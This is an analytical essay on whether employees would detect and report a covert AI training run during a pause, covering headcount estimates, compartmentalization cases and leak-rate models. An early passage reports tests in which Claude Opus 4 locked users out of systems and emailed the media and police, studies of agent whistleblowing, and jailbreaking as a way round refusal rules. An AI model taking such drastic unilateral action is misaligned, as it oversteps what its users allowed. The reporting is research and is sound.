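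The idea is attractive because if agents refused to work on a forbidden run, the developer would have to find a way around the refusals or use more engineers, who could become witnesses. Scher and Thiergart rate the proposal's feasibility as medium and give a timescale of "1–100? years", which reflects how little anyone knows about controlling much more capable systems. The obvious weakness today is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its rules. Scher and Thiergart still think the rule might be worth having because it could be cheap to introduce.

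The proposal is even weaker for a company's voluntary pause, because the developer that wants to break the pause also trains the model and could keep a version without the rule for its own use. An agent would also need to recognise the breach. An agent asked to speed up data-loading code may have no way of knowing which run the code is for, and many human employees have the same problem.

In tests, some models have gone beyond refusing and reported wrongdoing. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 described trials in which the model had command-line access and instructions to take initiative. When it found serious wrongdoing by its users, it sometimes locked them out of systems or emailed the media and law enforcement. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged various kinds of misconduct and found that the rate of reporting differed widely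 between model families. Models reported more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow.

That last result is discouraging, since agents on a covert run would mostly have complex tasks and detailed workflows. An honest agent might also be unable to send a report if the developer blocked internet access, as OpenAI did when it restarted training in October 2026. For now, it seems safer to assume that agents reduce the number of witnesses than to count them as witnesses.

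### Low, middle and high estimates

The middle estimates below assume a well-equipped developer in late 2026 that uses agents for much of the coding. For the pretraining run, they assume a new model on a cluster that the staff already understand, with a training team of 20 instead of 40. In each pair, the first number is how many people must know the purpose, and the second is how many would only notice activity, including staff at outside suppliers.

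| Job | Small RL run | New pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise the run | 2 + 0 | 5 + 0 |
| Allocate chips | 1 + 3 | 3 + 7 |
| Prepare data or tasks | 2 + 3 | 7 + 23 |
| Write and run training code | 4 + 4 | 20 + 20 |
| Keep the cluster working | 0 + 10 | 5 + 80 |
| Evaluate the model | 2 + 4 | 10 + 20 |
| Security and finance | 1 + 4 | 10 + 30 |
| **Total** | **12 + 28** | **60 + 180** |

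The sizes of the core groups behind R1 and GPT-4 support the estimates of how many people the training code would need reasonably well. The estimates of how many others would notice the run are much less certain, because they depend on how a company arranges its buildings, shifts and internal records. A developer could also reduce the number for training code by dividing the work so that fewer people understood the whole.

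The low estimates start from Paino's five to ten people for pretraining and add a few for approval, chips, testing and security. The high estimate for RL is close to the total number of people named on DeepSeek's R1 paper. The high estimate for pretraining starts from the "hundreds of people" behind GPT-4.5 and adds suppliers' staff. Even the low estimate for pretraining includes more people who know the run's purpose than the middle estimate for RL, so staff are likely to be better witnesses to a pretraining run that breaks the pause than to a small RL run.

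| Run | Estimate | Must know the purpose | Would only notice activity | Total | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small RL run | Low | 3 | 5 | 8 | One leader and two researchers reuse existing code and tasks, agents do most of the work, and the run fits within the team's usual share of chips |
| Small RL run | Middle | 12 | 28 | 40 | The method is familiar but some tasks are new, agents write much of the code, and a separate group tests the model |
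| Small RL run | High | 50 | 150 | 200 | The method is new, several teams build tasks and scoring programs, and agents save little labour |
| New pretraining run | Low | 15 | 35 | 50 | The developer reuses its latest recipe on a familiar cluster, finished the data before the pause, and has no serious failures |
| New pretraining run | Middle | 60 | 180 | 240 | The model is new but the cluster is familiar, agents halve the training team, and some faults require outside specialists |
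| New pretraining run | High | 250 | 550 | 800 | The model, software and cluster are all new, the run spans several sites, and repeated failures bring in more staff |

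## Could the work be divided or mislabelled so that few people know?

A developer can to some extent limit how many people know a project's purpose through compartmentalization, which means dividing work so that each person knows only what their own task requires. This reduces the number of people who understand the project, but not the number who work on it. In the middle estimate for a new pretraining run, 60 people know the purpose. If the developer divided the work more finely, some of them might only notice activity, but about 240 people would still see something.

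The developer could also mislabel the work by recording forbidden training as something the pause permits, such as serving customers, evaluation or safety research. People who notice the activity would then have an ordinary explanation for it.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-known example of compartmentalization is the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to show that the programme employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. At the two largest sites, 17 to 20 per cent of construction workers left each month, so many more people had worked on the programme by August 1945. Wellerstein estimates the total at about half a million, or one American in 250.

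Very few Manhattan Project workers knew what they were building. In 1945, *Life* magazine guessed that a few dozen people had understood the project's full meaning and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. The first figure is probably too low, because many of the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, must have known what it was for. But even if everyone at Los Alamos knew, they numbered at most a couple of thousand, less than 2 per cent of the project's peak workforce.

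General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, achieved this with strict rules. According to the Nuclear Museum, supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, and workers could not discuss their jobs with anyone. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials on uranium-separation machines without knowing what the machines did. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how many workers learned the purpose of their jobs from radio reports about Hiroshima.

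Classified information still reached unauthorised people in more than 1,500 cases, according to the Manhattan Project's official history, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most seem to have been accidents. In 1943, several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. In 1944, a reporter on holiday in New Mexico came across Los Alamos and described the "mystery town" in the *Cleveland Press*.

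These fragments did little damage because hardly anyone could fit them together. Clues to a covert training run could be just as hard to connect if one employee mentioned a busy cluster and another mentioned a colleague who had stopped coming to meetings. But most Americans in 1943 had no reason to wonder whether their government was building an atomic bomb, whereas people watching a training pause know what a breach would be. Someone who knows what to look for can infer a lot from small clues. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing articles on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it.

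Soviet spies later supplied much more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb's design at Los Alamos, passed on secrets, and investigators did not identify him until 1950. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the official American history, written in 1944, which claims that prompt action had stopped spies from obtaining any substantial amount of information.

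Compartmentalization gave little protection against Fuchs because he needed the secrets to do his job. A developer would likewise have to tell the people at the centre of a covert training run what they were working on. But Fuchs told a foreign government, and the American public learned nothing from him. A rival state that found out about a covert run might also keep it secret.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

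Some Volkswagen employees hid illegal software from American regulators for years, without the wartime patriotism or threat of prison that the Manhattan Project relied on to keep people quiet. In a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that six supervisors and an unspecified number of other employees had taken part in the deception between 2006 and 2015.

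The software detected when a diesel car was in an official emissions test and turned its pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea from Audi, a subsidiary, which gave its version the innocent name "acoustic function". The people who worked with it still knew what it was for. In May 2006, one engineer warned colleagues by email that the function existed purely to beat the test and that they could not use it in that form.

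A false description fooled outsiders more easily than insiders. Around 2014, Volkswagen updated the software in existing cars to make it better at recognising an emissions test, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

Several engineers objected, but only inside the company. In autumn 2006 they took their concerns to the head of engine development, who decided to continue and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, parts began to fail in cars on the road, and engineers suspected that the cars were stuck in test mode. To explain the fault, they had to describe the software to two more supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document they had used. A failure during a covert training run might likewise force the people involved to tell others. Some employees objected again before a supervisor approved the improved version of the software in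 April 2013.

Outsiders began to uncover the scheme by testing the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University tested three on the road and found that two emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, more than seven years after engineers first objected. California's air regulator then ran its own tests and asked increasingly detailed questions, while supervisors kept hiding the cause into 2015. By the time the scheme ended, Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

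The Volkswagen case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on staff. The engineers understood the software and some thought it was wrong, but years passed without an effective report to a regulator. Without a witness, a hidden training run might last longer than Volkswagen's software did, because outsiders cannot test a model that a developer keeps to itself the way they could buy a car and test its exhaust.

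### What staff at an AI developer would notice

If a developer recorded forbidden training as permitted work, employees in different jobs would see different parts of it. The inferences in the table are based on how developers organise this work, and no one appears to have tested them on real staff.

| Role | What the person might notice | What they would need to know to recognise a breach |
|---|---|---|
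| Chip allocator | A large booking that lasts for weeks while other projects go short | Whether the team named in the booking is using the chips |
| Data-centre technician | High power use and broken parts | What kind of work the chips are doing |
| Engineer who runs customer products | Chips booked for customers that don't match customer demand | What those chips are really doing |
| Evaluator | A test that their team did not request, or a model they can't identify | When the developer trained the model |
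| Safety researcher | A project in their field that no colleague seems to work on | What the run is meant to achieve |
| Training engineer | A model's weights changing and its results improving | Whether the pause allows this run |
| Teammate | A colleague who disappears from their usual work | Where the colleague went and why |

The team named in a false label can contradict it most easily. If the records list evaluators as the users of a cluster for most of December, those evaluators know whether they used it. The length of the job would also help expose a false label, because most tests are much shorter than pretraining. It would help less with reinforcement learning, which looks more like the permitted work.

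Safety research would be the hardest label to question, because it often involves training that a partial pause permits. The label could also be partly true. A run might test a new safeguard and also make the model better at writing code, and few employees would know which purpose mattered more.

Missing colleagues would be weak evidence by themselves, since developers also reassign staff openly during a pause. The evidence would be stronger if several pretraining specialists and a large block of chips disappeared at the same time.

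Employees might also notice that a model is better than they can explain. Scher suggests that outside evaluators look for unexplained gains, but warns that researchers can't yet predict reliably how much a given amount of computing power or data will improve a model. A surprising result is therefore a reason to investigate, but can't prove a breach. A developer could keep most staff from noticing by limiting their access to the model, but would then get less use out of it.

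### What secrecy costs the developer

People who don't know what a project is for can't tell when something is dangerously wrong with it. *Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, gives an example from the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos had sent instructions for measuring how much of the plant's uranium was uranium 235, the explosive kind, but the staff never got the measurements right. The Army wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but Emilio Segrè, a physicist there, insisted on going to Oak Ridge to see for himself.

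Segrè saw workers moving a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium in the same way. The Army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough of it to be dangerous. But water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a deadly reaction in a solution needs less than a hundredth as much uranium. After Segrè raised the alarm, scientists at Los Alamos had to work out how much material the plant could safely keep together. According to Feynman, the Army first responded that nobody should have told the workers anything, because now they were upset.

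Secrecy could similarly slow the repair of a covert training run. An engineer who sees only one piece of code may not realise that a fault elsewhere is causing the problem. Such restricted access would have made the GPT-4.5 bug even harder to trace. Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific talks because the hardest problems required open discussion. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo in which Oppenheimer sought a compromise between the free exchange that scientists wanted and Groves's rules.

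People also get round rules that make their work tedious. Feynman recalls a colleague who was deciding which Los Alamos documents to declassify after the war. The man got tired of running to the guarded library, so he had every document copied and put the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. All nine had the same combination, which Feynman guessed.

A modern developer would face these practical problems and might also damage trust among its staff. OpenAI's recent leak investigation gives some idea of how. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says the designs of OpenAI's models are among the company's most closely guarded secrets. In September 2026, OpenAI asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones because it suspected them of leaking design details, and it fired them on 1 October.

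OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a reply from OpenAI's research leaders, who say that critical debate about safety happens every day and that they encourage it. Whichever account is right, such an investigation gives employees a reason to ask fewer questions about projects that aren't theirs.

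Anthropic's staff are also not supposed to share model architectures, the basic designs of its models, even with METR, because the company considers this information likely to leak.

These examples mostly show developers keeping designs from outsiders, and a fair number of employees may still know about them. At OpenAI, the dismissed researchers knew enough about possible new architectures to argue against them. One of them had posted an outside proposal on the subject in a chat channel with about two dozen staff, including the chief scientist. Another, Jasmine Wang, says she could still open an executive's email nearly a year after asking the company to remove her access. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

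If developers restrict internal knowledge further, a covert run will become easier to hide. A closed project attracts attention in a company where researchers usually know what their colleagues are training, but staff get used to not asking when many projects are already closed for commercial reasons.

### A register of runs that staff can read

A false label would be riskier if the developer showed it to more people. Scher proposes that developers keep records of important activities, including what their chips are doing, and give inspectors selected records on request. Scher also gives the option of a cryptographically signed ledger of the developer's code, which inspectors could audit later.

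A developer could go further and let all its technical staff read a register of training runs. For each run above a stated size, the register would list the dates, cluster, number of chips, model and team responsible, and would state which of the pause's terms allowed the run.

The register would help people combine what they know. Suppose a technician sees a cluster running at full power for three weeks, and the register lists the evaluation team as its user. The technician has no reason to doubt this, but an evaluator who reads the same entry may know that it is false. If the run isn't in the register, the technician can notice the omission without help. A false or missing entry would also be easier to report than a breach of the pause, because the employee would not have to interpret the pause's terms.

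The register would be less useful for detecting runs below the size limit or safety research with a second purpose, since every detail in the entry could be accurate. Regular meetings at which teams explained their runs would help reveal a second purpose, because colleagues could ask what the results were for. Staff would also need to know the rules. Scher recommends teaching researchers what an agreement forbids and how to report a breach, and expects this to be relatively cheap.

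The main drawback of a register is the security risk. A few weeks before the dismissals at OpenAI, authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive meetings at the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A register could leave out architectures, data and training methods, which are worth much more to a rival than a list of dates. But the dates and chip numbers might still show when to expect a new model, and the name of a cluster could help a thief decide where to look for the model's weights. That risk seems acceptable during a declared pause, when the developer is asking others to believe that certain runs are not happening.

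The developer would probably want to record who read each entry, to trace spies. The same record would identify an employee who looked up a suspicious run before reporting it. An outside body could hold the reading records and release them only for a genuine theft investigation, but employees would have to trust that body more than they trusted their managers.

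## How long would the secret last, and what does silence show?

Suppose 100 people knew about a covert training run, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it (the leak rate). The secret would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting through a six-week pause, but would probably come out within two years. Silence during a short pause is therefore weak evidence that the developer is keeping its word. This result depends heavily on the assumed leak rate, which nobody appears to have measured for staff at AI developers.

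The best-known attempt to estimate a leak rate comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes asked how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could have stayed secret. He hoped to show that such plots would need too many people to last.

### Grimes's formula

Grimes assumes that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance each year of revealing it, on purpose or by accident. He also assumes that people act independently and that one leak is enough to end the secret. He leaves out the possibility that an outsider uncovers it. The chance L that the secret has come out after t years is then:

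L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people who know, p is the leak rate, and e is about 2.718. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, so all N stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. φ is therefore the chance that at least one of them talks within a year. Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year. By a standard result for rare, independent events, the chance of no leak in t years is e^(−tφ), and L is the chance of at least one leak in that time.

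Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that had come out. PRISM was the internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third case was misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. He assumed that each secret had reached a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p.

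| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Fitted leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% (about 1 in 240,000) |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% (about 1 in 240,000) |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% (about 1 in 4,100) |

Grimes used the lowest rate, which favours the conspirators. Even so, he calculated that a faked moon landing known to all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

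Grimes calculated from the same figures that 125 people could keep a secret for a hundred years with no more than a 5 per cent risk of a leak. If that were right, the staff behind a covert training run would be almost useless as witnesses.

### Three cases, all of them exposed

There are good reasons to doubt the fitted rates. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, the journalist Martin Robbins (2017) objected that the numbers of people involved were guesses. Grimes's figure for PRISM is the entire staff of the NSA, but Robbins thought that hundreds or even tens of people might have known. If 300 people knew, the leak rate would be 100 times higher. Grimes knew this and deliberately chose large numbers, because they lower the estimate of p.

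A different problem makes the estimate too high. All three secrets in the sample came out, and any secrets still being kept are missing from it. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes this a central objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). If only one secret like PRISM in ten came out within six years, instead of one in two, the fitted rate would fall to about a seventh of Grimes's figure. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, describes the same mistake in organisations that hunt for spies. They underestimate how many spies they have because the best ones may never be found.

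Grimes accepted that his choice of cases might bias the result, but he thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. He added that even small conspiracies, such as Watergate, had been exposed quickly. But Watergate is also a secret that was exposed, so it doesn't answer the objection. Since nobody knows how large either bias is, his lowest rate is not a safe minimum.

The cases also differ greatly. Hagen points out that the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so the main people they deceived were the patients. Snowden took great personal risks to reveal a programme that few people could have exposed. The FBI scandal involved fairly ordinary bad laboratory practice. Given these differences, it is not surprising that the highest fitted rate is 60 times the lowest.

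In a discussion on the journal's website, the economist Richard Tol objected that three estimates were too few to support any conclusion, and the editor who had handled the paper replied that three were better than none. Tol seems right about the leak rate, but the general idea that large groups leak sooner than small ones doesn't depend on that rate.

Another objection, which Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith, is that no conspirator revealed any of the three secrets. Frederic Whitehurst exposed FBI laboratory work he had no part in. Peter Buxtun learned about the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service and went to the press when managers ignored him. Hagen replies that both men, like Snowden, worked inside or for the institutions they exposed. This is mildly encouraging for a training pause, because someone outside the covert team might work out what it was doing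 and report it.

### Errors in the formula

Grimes also applied his formula to groups that shrink as their members die. In one example, the chance that the secret had come out rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell. A reader, nmrqip (2016), explained why this is a mistake in a comment titled *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. A secret that has come out can't become secret again, so the chance that it has come out should never fall.

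Grimes had put a changing number of people into a formula that works only for a fixed number. His *Correction* (2016) replaced tφ with an integral, which adds up the risk at each moment. His main results assumed a fixed number, so they did not change.

The correction left another fault in place. Because φ is a probability, it can't be greater than 1, however many people know. Grimes's yearly formula therefore never gives more than a 63 per cent chance of exposure within one year (1 − e^(−1)). Even if a million people knew and each was very likely to talk, the chance would take about three years to reach 95 per cent. Grimes's shortest times to exposure, a little under 3.2 years for plots involving more than 700,000 people, are just above that limit.

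The ceiling comes from using a probability as if it were a rate. If 1,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance per year of talking, the expected number of leaks is N × p, or about ten a year, and it has no upper limit as N grows. *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), on the Dutch sceptics' site Kloptdatwel, makes this point in a footnote. It adds that the error hardly affects the three fitted cases but makes Grimes's formula predict exposure too late for very large groups. With N × p, a faked moon landing would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure after 1.8 years instead of 3.7.

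So the fault does not make the conspiracy theories that Grimes wanted to refute any more plausible. It could matter for a pause, though, if AI staff leak much more readily than his cases suggest. For 1,000 people with a leak rate of 1 per cent, his formula gives a 39 per cent chance of exposure within six months, while using N × p gives 99 per cent.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) shows the fault clearly. It extends the model to a growing group and measures time in weeks. For the largest imaginary plot, which includes drug companies, telecoms companies, health bodies and researchers, it finds a 50 per cent chance of exposure within four weeks. The yearly formula could not have given more than about 7 per cent, because its ceiling applies to a year and not to a week, whereas a sound formula would give the same answer in either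 unit.

### A simpler calculation

Replacing φ with N × p removes the ceiling and makes the arithmetic easier. The chance P that at least one person reveals the secret within t years becomes:

P = 1 − e^(−Npt)

If N people must keep the secret for t years, the total is N × t person-years. For 100 people and six months, that is 50 person-years. At a leak rate of 1 per cent per person-year, the expected number of leaks is 0.5. The chance of no leak is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 39 per cent.

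The table repeats the calculation for other periods, a smaller group and the highest and lowest rates that Grimes fitted.

| People who know | Leak rate per year | Six weeks | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% (assumed) | 11% | 39% | 86% |
| 10 | 1% (assumed) | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
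| 100 | 0.00041% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.00041% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.0005% | 0.002% | 0.008% |

At the assumed leak rate, 100 people would probably leak the secret within two years, but at Grimes's lowest rate the chance is less than one in a thousand. No plausible disagreement about headcounts would change the chance that much. The earlier middle estimates were that 60 people know the purpose of a pretraining run and 12 know the purpose of a small RL run. If the leak rate is 1 per cent, the chance of a leak over six months is 26 per cent for the pretraining run and 6 per cent for the RL run.

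The same calculation applies if the group grows, for example because engineers need specialists to fix a fault. A team that grew steadily from 20 to 100 people over six months would average 60, so its risk would also be 26 per cent.

These figures assume that the leak rate is constant from the first day. That is unlikely for deliberate reports, because people need time to notice a breach, confirm it and decide what to do. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers in 15 industries. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which could easily be too late for a six-week pause. Half of the first reports were internal, so outsiders would not have heard them. If nobody who knew about a covert run spoke in the first month, the chance of a leak within six weeks would fall from 11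 to about 4 per cent.

Beri and Baker's cases can't be used to estimate p, because they were drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and so include nobody who kept quiet.

People still know the secret after a pause ends, so a developer that wanted to protect its reputation for years would have to consider the continuing risk of exposure. But Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. If a developer finished a forbidden run in six weeks and staff exposed it a year later, the developer would already have had the model for a year.

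### Turning silence into evidence

Bayes's rule is a way to work out how much evidence should change a belief. It starts with a prior, which is how likely the belief seemed before the evidence arrived. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer is cheating on its pause, then hears nothing from its staff for six months.

An outsider who thinks a developer has a 20 per cent chance of cheating would expect 200 out of 1,000 such developers to be cheating and 800 to be honest. If 100 people at each cheating developer know about the covert run, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking it, staff would expose about 79 of the 200 cheats within six months and 121 would remain hidden. If nobody makes false accusations, all 800 honest developers would be silent too. Of the 921 silent developers, 121 would be cheating, or 13 per cent. Six months of silence should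 therefore lower the outsider's suspicion from 20 to 13 per cent.

The rule does the same thing with probabilities. It multiplies the prior by the chance of silence if the developer is cheating, then divides by the total chance of silence:

(0.20 × 0.61) ÷ (0.20 × 0.61 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.13

After six weeks, staff would have exposed only 22 of the 200 cheats, so silence would lower the outsider's suspicion to 18 per cent. Two years of silence would lower it to 3 per cent. The LessWrong commenter who expected a whistleblower if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead was reasoning along these lines, but on these assumptions, silence over a six-week delay would reduce suspicion by only about two percentage points.

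Silence changes the outsider's suspicion only to the extent that a cheating developer would have been less likely to stay silent than an honest one. If ten people knew the secret instead of 100, six months of silence would lower the suspicion only from 20 per cent to 19 per cent. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, it would fall by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point, even if 100 people knew.

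Someone who began with a 50 per cent suspicion, instead of 20, would still put it at 38 per cent after six months of silence, so a rival who distrusted the developer from the start would have little reason to relax. False accusations would weaken the evidence a little further, because honest developers would not always be silent either. If one honest developer in ten attracted a false report within six months, silence would lower the original 20 per cent to 14 instead of 13.

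### Reports that nobody believes

Outsiders observe only whether a report has reached and convinced them, so someone may have talked without their knowing. If they believe only half of true reports, the effective leak rate is half of p, and six months of silence lowers a 20 per cent suspicion to 16 per cent. If they believe only a quarter, the suspicion falls to 18 per cent.

Hagen gives several examples of confessions that changed few minds. Lloyd Jowers said he had played a small part in the assassination of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A jury in a civil case brought by King's family agreed, but the government dismissed the story and the press paid little attention. Hagen uses the case to undermine Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, though he does not claim that Jowers was telling the truth.

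In one of Grimes's own cases, an insider spoke up internally for years while the public heard nothing. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997, and Grimes dates the exposure to 1998.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models mathematically how a true report can fail in hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, managers look at how many colleagues support a report before deciding whether to accept it. Supporting it means giving evidence, which could draw attention to a colleague's own conduct. Colleagues also damage their reputations if they support a report that managers then reject. Each therefore speaks up only if the problem seems serious enough for others to speak up too. Below that level of seriousness, they all keep quiet, including those who privately believe the report.

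In this model, protecting the reporter's job can produce more reports without making managers accept more of them. Ercole has not fitted the model to data, and a hospital manager is in a different position from a journalist or regulator judging a claim about an AI developer. The comparison would be closer if only colleagues who had worked on the covert run could confirm an engineer's story.

### When everyone has the same reason to keep quiet

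Grimes's formula and the simpler one both treat each person's chance of leaking as independent of everyone else's. But people at one company have the same managers and lawyers and hear the same news. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, for example, could have affected every other employee's willingness to talk. If 100 people stay silent because they all fear the same thing, their silence is much weaker evidence than if each had decided independently.

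Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a common fear would silence everyone who knew about a covert run. Otherwise, they would act independently with a leak rate of 1 per cent. The chance that a cheating developer's staff stay silent for six months rises from 61 to 80 per cent:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.61) = 0.80

The outsider's suspicion then falls from 20 to 17 per cent, instead of 13. More importantly, it can't fall below 11 per cent however long the silence lasts, because 100 of the 200 cheating developers would never face a leak, and the outsider couldn't tell them apart from the 800 honest ones.

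Adding more witnesses doesn't solve the problem of a fear they all share. If 1,000 people would know about a secret run, and each would decide independently whether to report it, six months of silence would reduce the probability of such a run to about 0.2 per cent. If there were an even chance that a shared fear would keep them all silent, the probability would still be 11 per cent.

Loyalty has a similar effect, and the developer can select staff for it. If it picked a team whose leak rate was 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, six months of silence from 100 people would lower suspicion only to 18 per cent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes ways for inspectors to hear from staff in confidence, but says it is unclear whether incentives for whistleblowers would overcome a major effort to divide the work and keep employees loyal. But if a team that had accepted the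 covert run came to believe that its leaders had lied about the reasons for it, loyalty could break suddenly and several people might talk at once after a long silence.

The next table shows how much each assumption weakens the evidence. It starts from a suspicion of 20 per cent and assumes 100 people know about the run. The leak rate is 1 per cent unless the table gives another figure.

| Assumption | After six weeks of silence | After six months | After two years |
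|---|---|---|---|
| People act independently and outsiders believe every report | 18% | 13% | 3% |
| Outsiders believe half of true reports | 19% | 16% | 8% |
| The developer picks a loyal team with a leak rate of 0.2% | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| There is a 50% chance that a common fear silences everyone | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Outsiders believe half of true reports, and there is a 50% chance of a common fear | 20% | 18% | 15% |

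Better reporting channels could make silence more informative. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proposes a system in which reports help decide when an audit takes place, but anyone who reports can plausibly deny having done so. If such a channel reduced the chance of a common fear from 50 to 20 per cent, two years of silence would lower the suspicion to 7 per cent instead of 12. But staff would have to know about the channel and trust it. An unused channel could mean that nothing was wrong or that everyone was afraid to use it.

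### Do product leaks justify a higher rate?

The press often reports on AI companies' unreleased products before the companies announce them. This is good reason to think that Grimes's lowest rate is far too low for gossip about new models. At that rate, a product that 1,000 employees knew about for six months would have only a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking.

But frequent leaks don't necessarily mean each person is likely to talk. Suppose again that 1,000 people know about each new product for six months, and that half of the products leak in that time. Each person's leak rate would be only about 0.14 per cent a year. Even if 95 per cent of products leaked, it would be 0.6 per cent, still below the 1 per cent used above. If only 100 people knew about each product, the two rates would be 1.4 and 6 per cent. Outsiders usually see the leak but don't know how many people kept the secret until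 then, so they can't tell which calculation is right.

Some product leaks also don't come from employees breaking a confidence. A company may leak details itself for publicity, or a customer testing an early version may talk. Counting these leaks would make employees seem more likely to leak than they are.

Revealing a covert run also differs from leaking a launch date because it accuses the company, and probably some colleagues, of deceiving the public. That would deter many employees, though a few who would never discuss a product might feel obliged to report a broken promise. A product rumour is eventually confirmed when the product launches, but a developer can keep denying a rumour about a covert run.

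Beri and Baker cite the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 about "SF-gossip" among the small circle of AI researchers in San Francisco. Such gossip could spread news of a covert run from one company to another. Yet Beri and Baker mention it as a reason why whistleblowers in AI might suffer serious social consequences, since they would risk losing friends across the whole industry. A close community may therefore produce many rumours about a run but few people willing to vouch for them.

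Product leaks don't justify a rate above 1 per cent for deliberate reports of a broken pause, and the true rate could well be lower. A higher rate is plausible for rumours, but outsiders would believe fewer of them. The 22 days of silence about OpenAI's restart don't establish the rate, because silence would be more likely than not even at 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of a leak in that time would be 6 per cent if 100 people knew and 45 per cent if 1,000 did.

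## Why might staff who know of a breach stay silent?

An employee who reported a breach of the pause could lose their job and a large amount of money, and might also damage a company they believe in. Many would be unsure whether the company had broken its commitment at all. These are the main reasons to think that the leak rate at an AI developer could be well below 1 per cent, and they could keep many employees silent at once.

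### Shares that staff can't yet sell

Staff at AI developers receive much of their pay as equity (shares or similar rights to part of the company's value), which vests, or becomes theirs, only after a set time at the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that staff there have to stay for six months before any equity vests. He left after four months and gave up all of his. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

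Vested equity in a private company is still hard to turn into cash because it isn't traded on a stock exchange. Staff mostly wait for a tender offer, in which the company or its investors buy shares at a set price. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that OpenAI recently bought roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at an $852 billion valuation. Between these sales, people can own valuable shares but have little money to spend. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started his own company and was trying not to think about his locked-up OpenAI equity. Someone in his position still depends on the company after leaving it.

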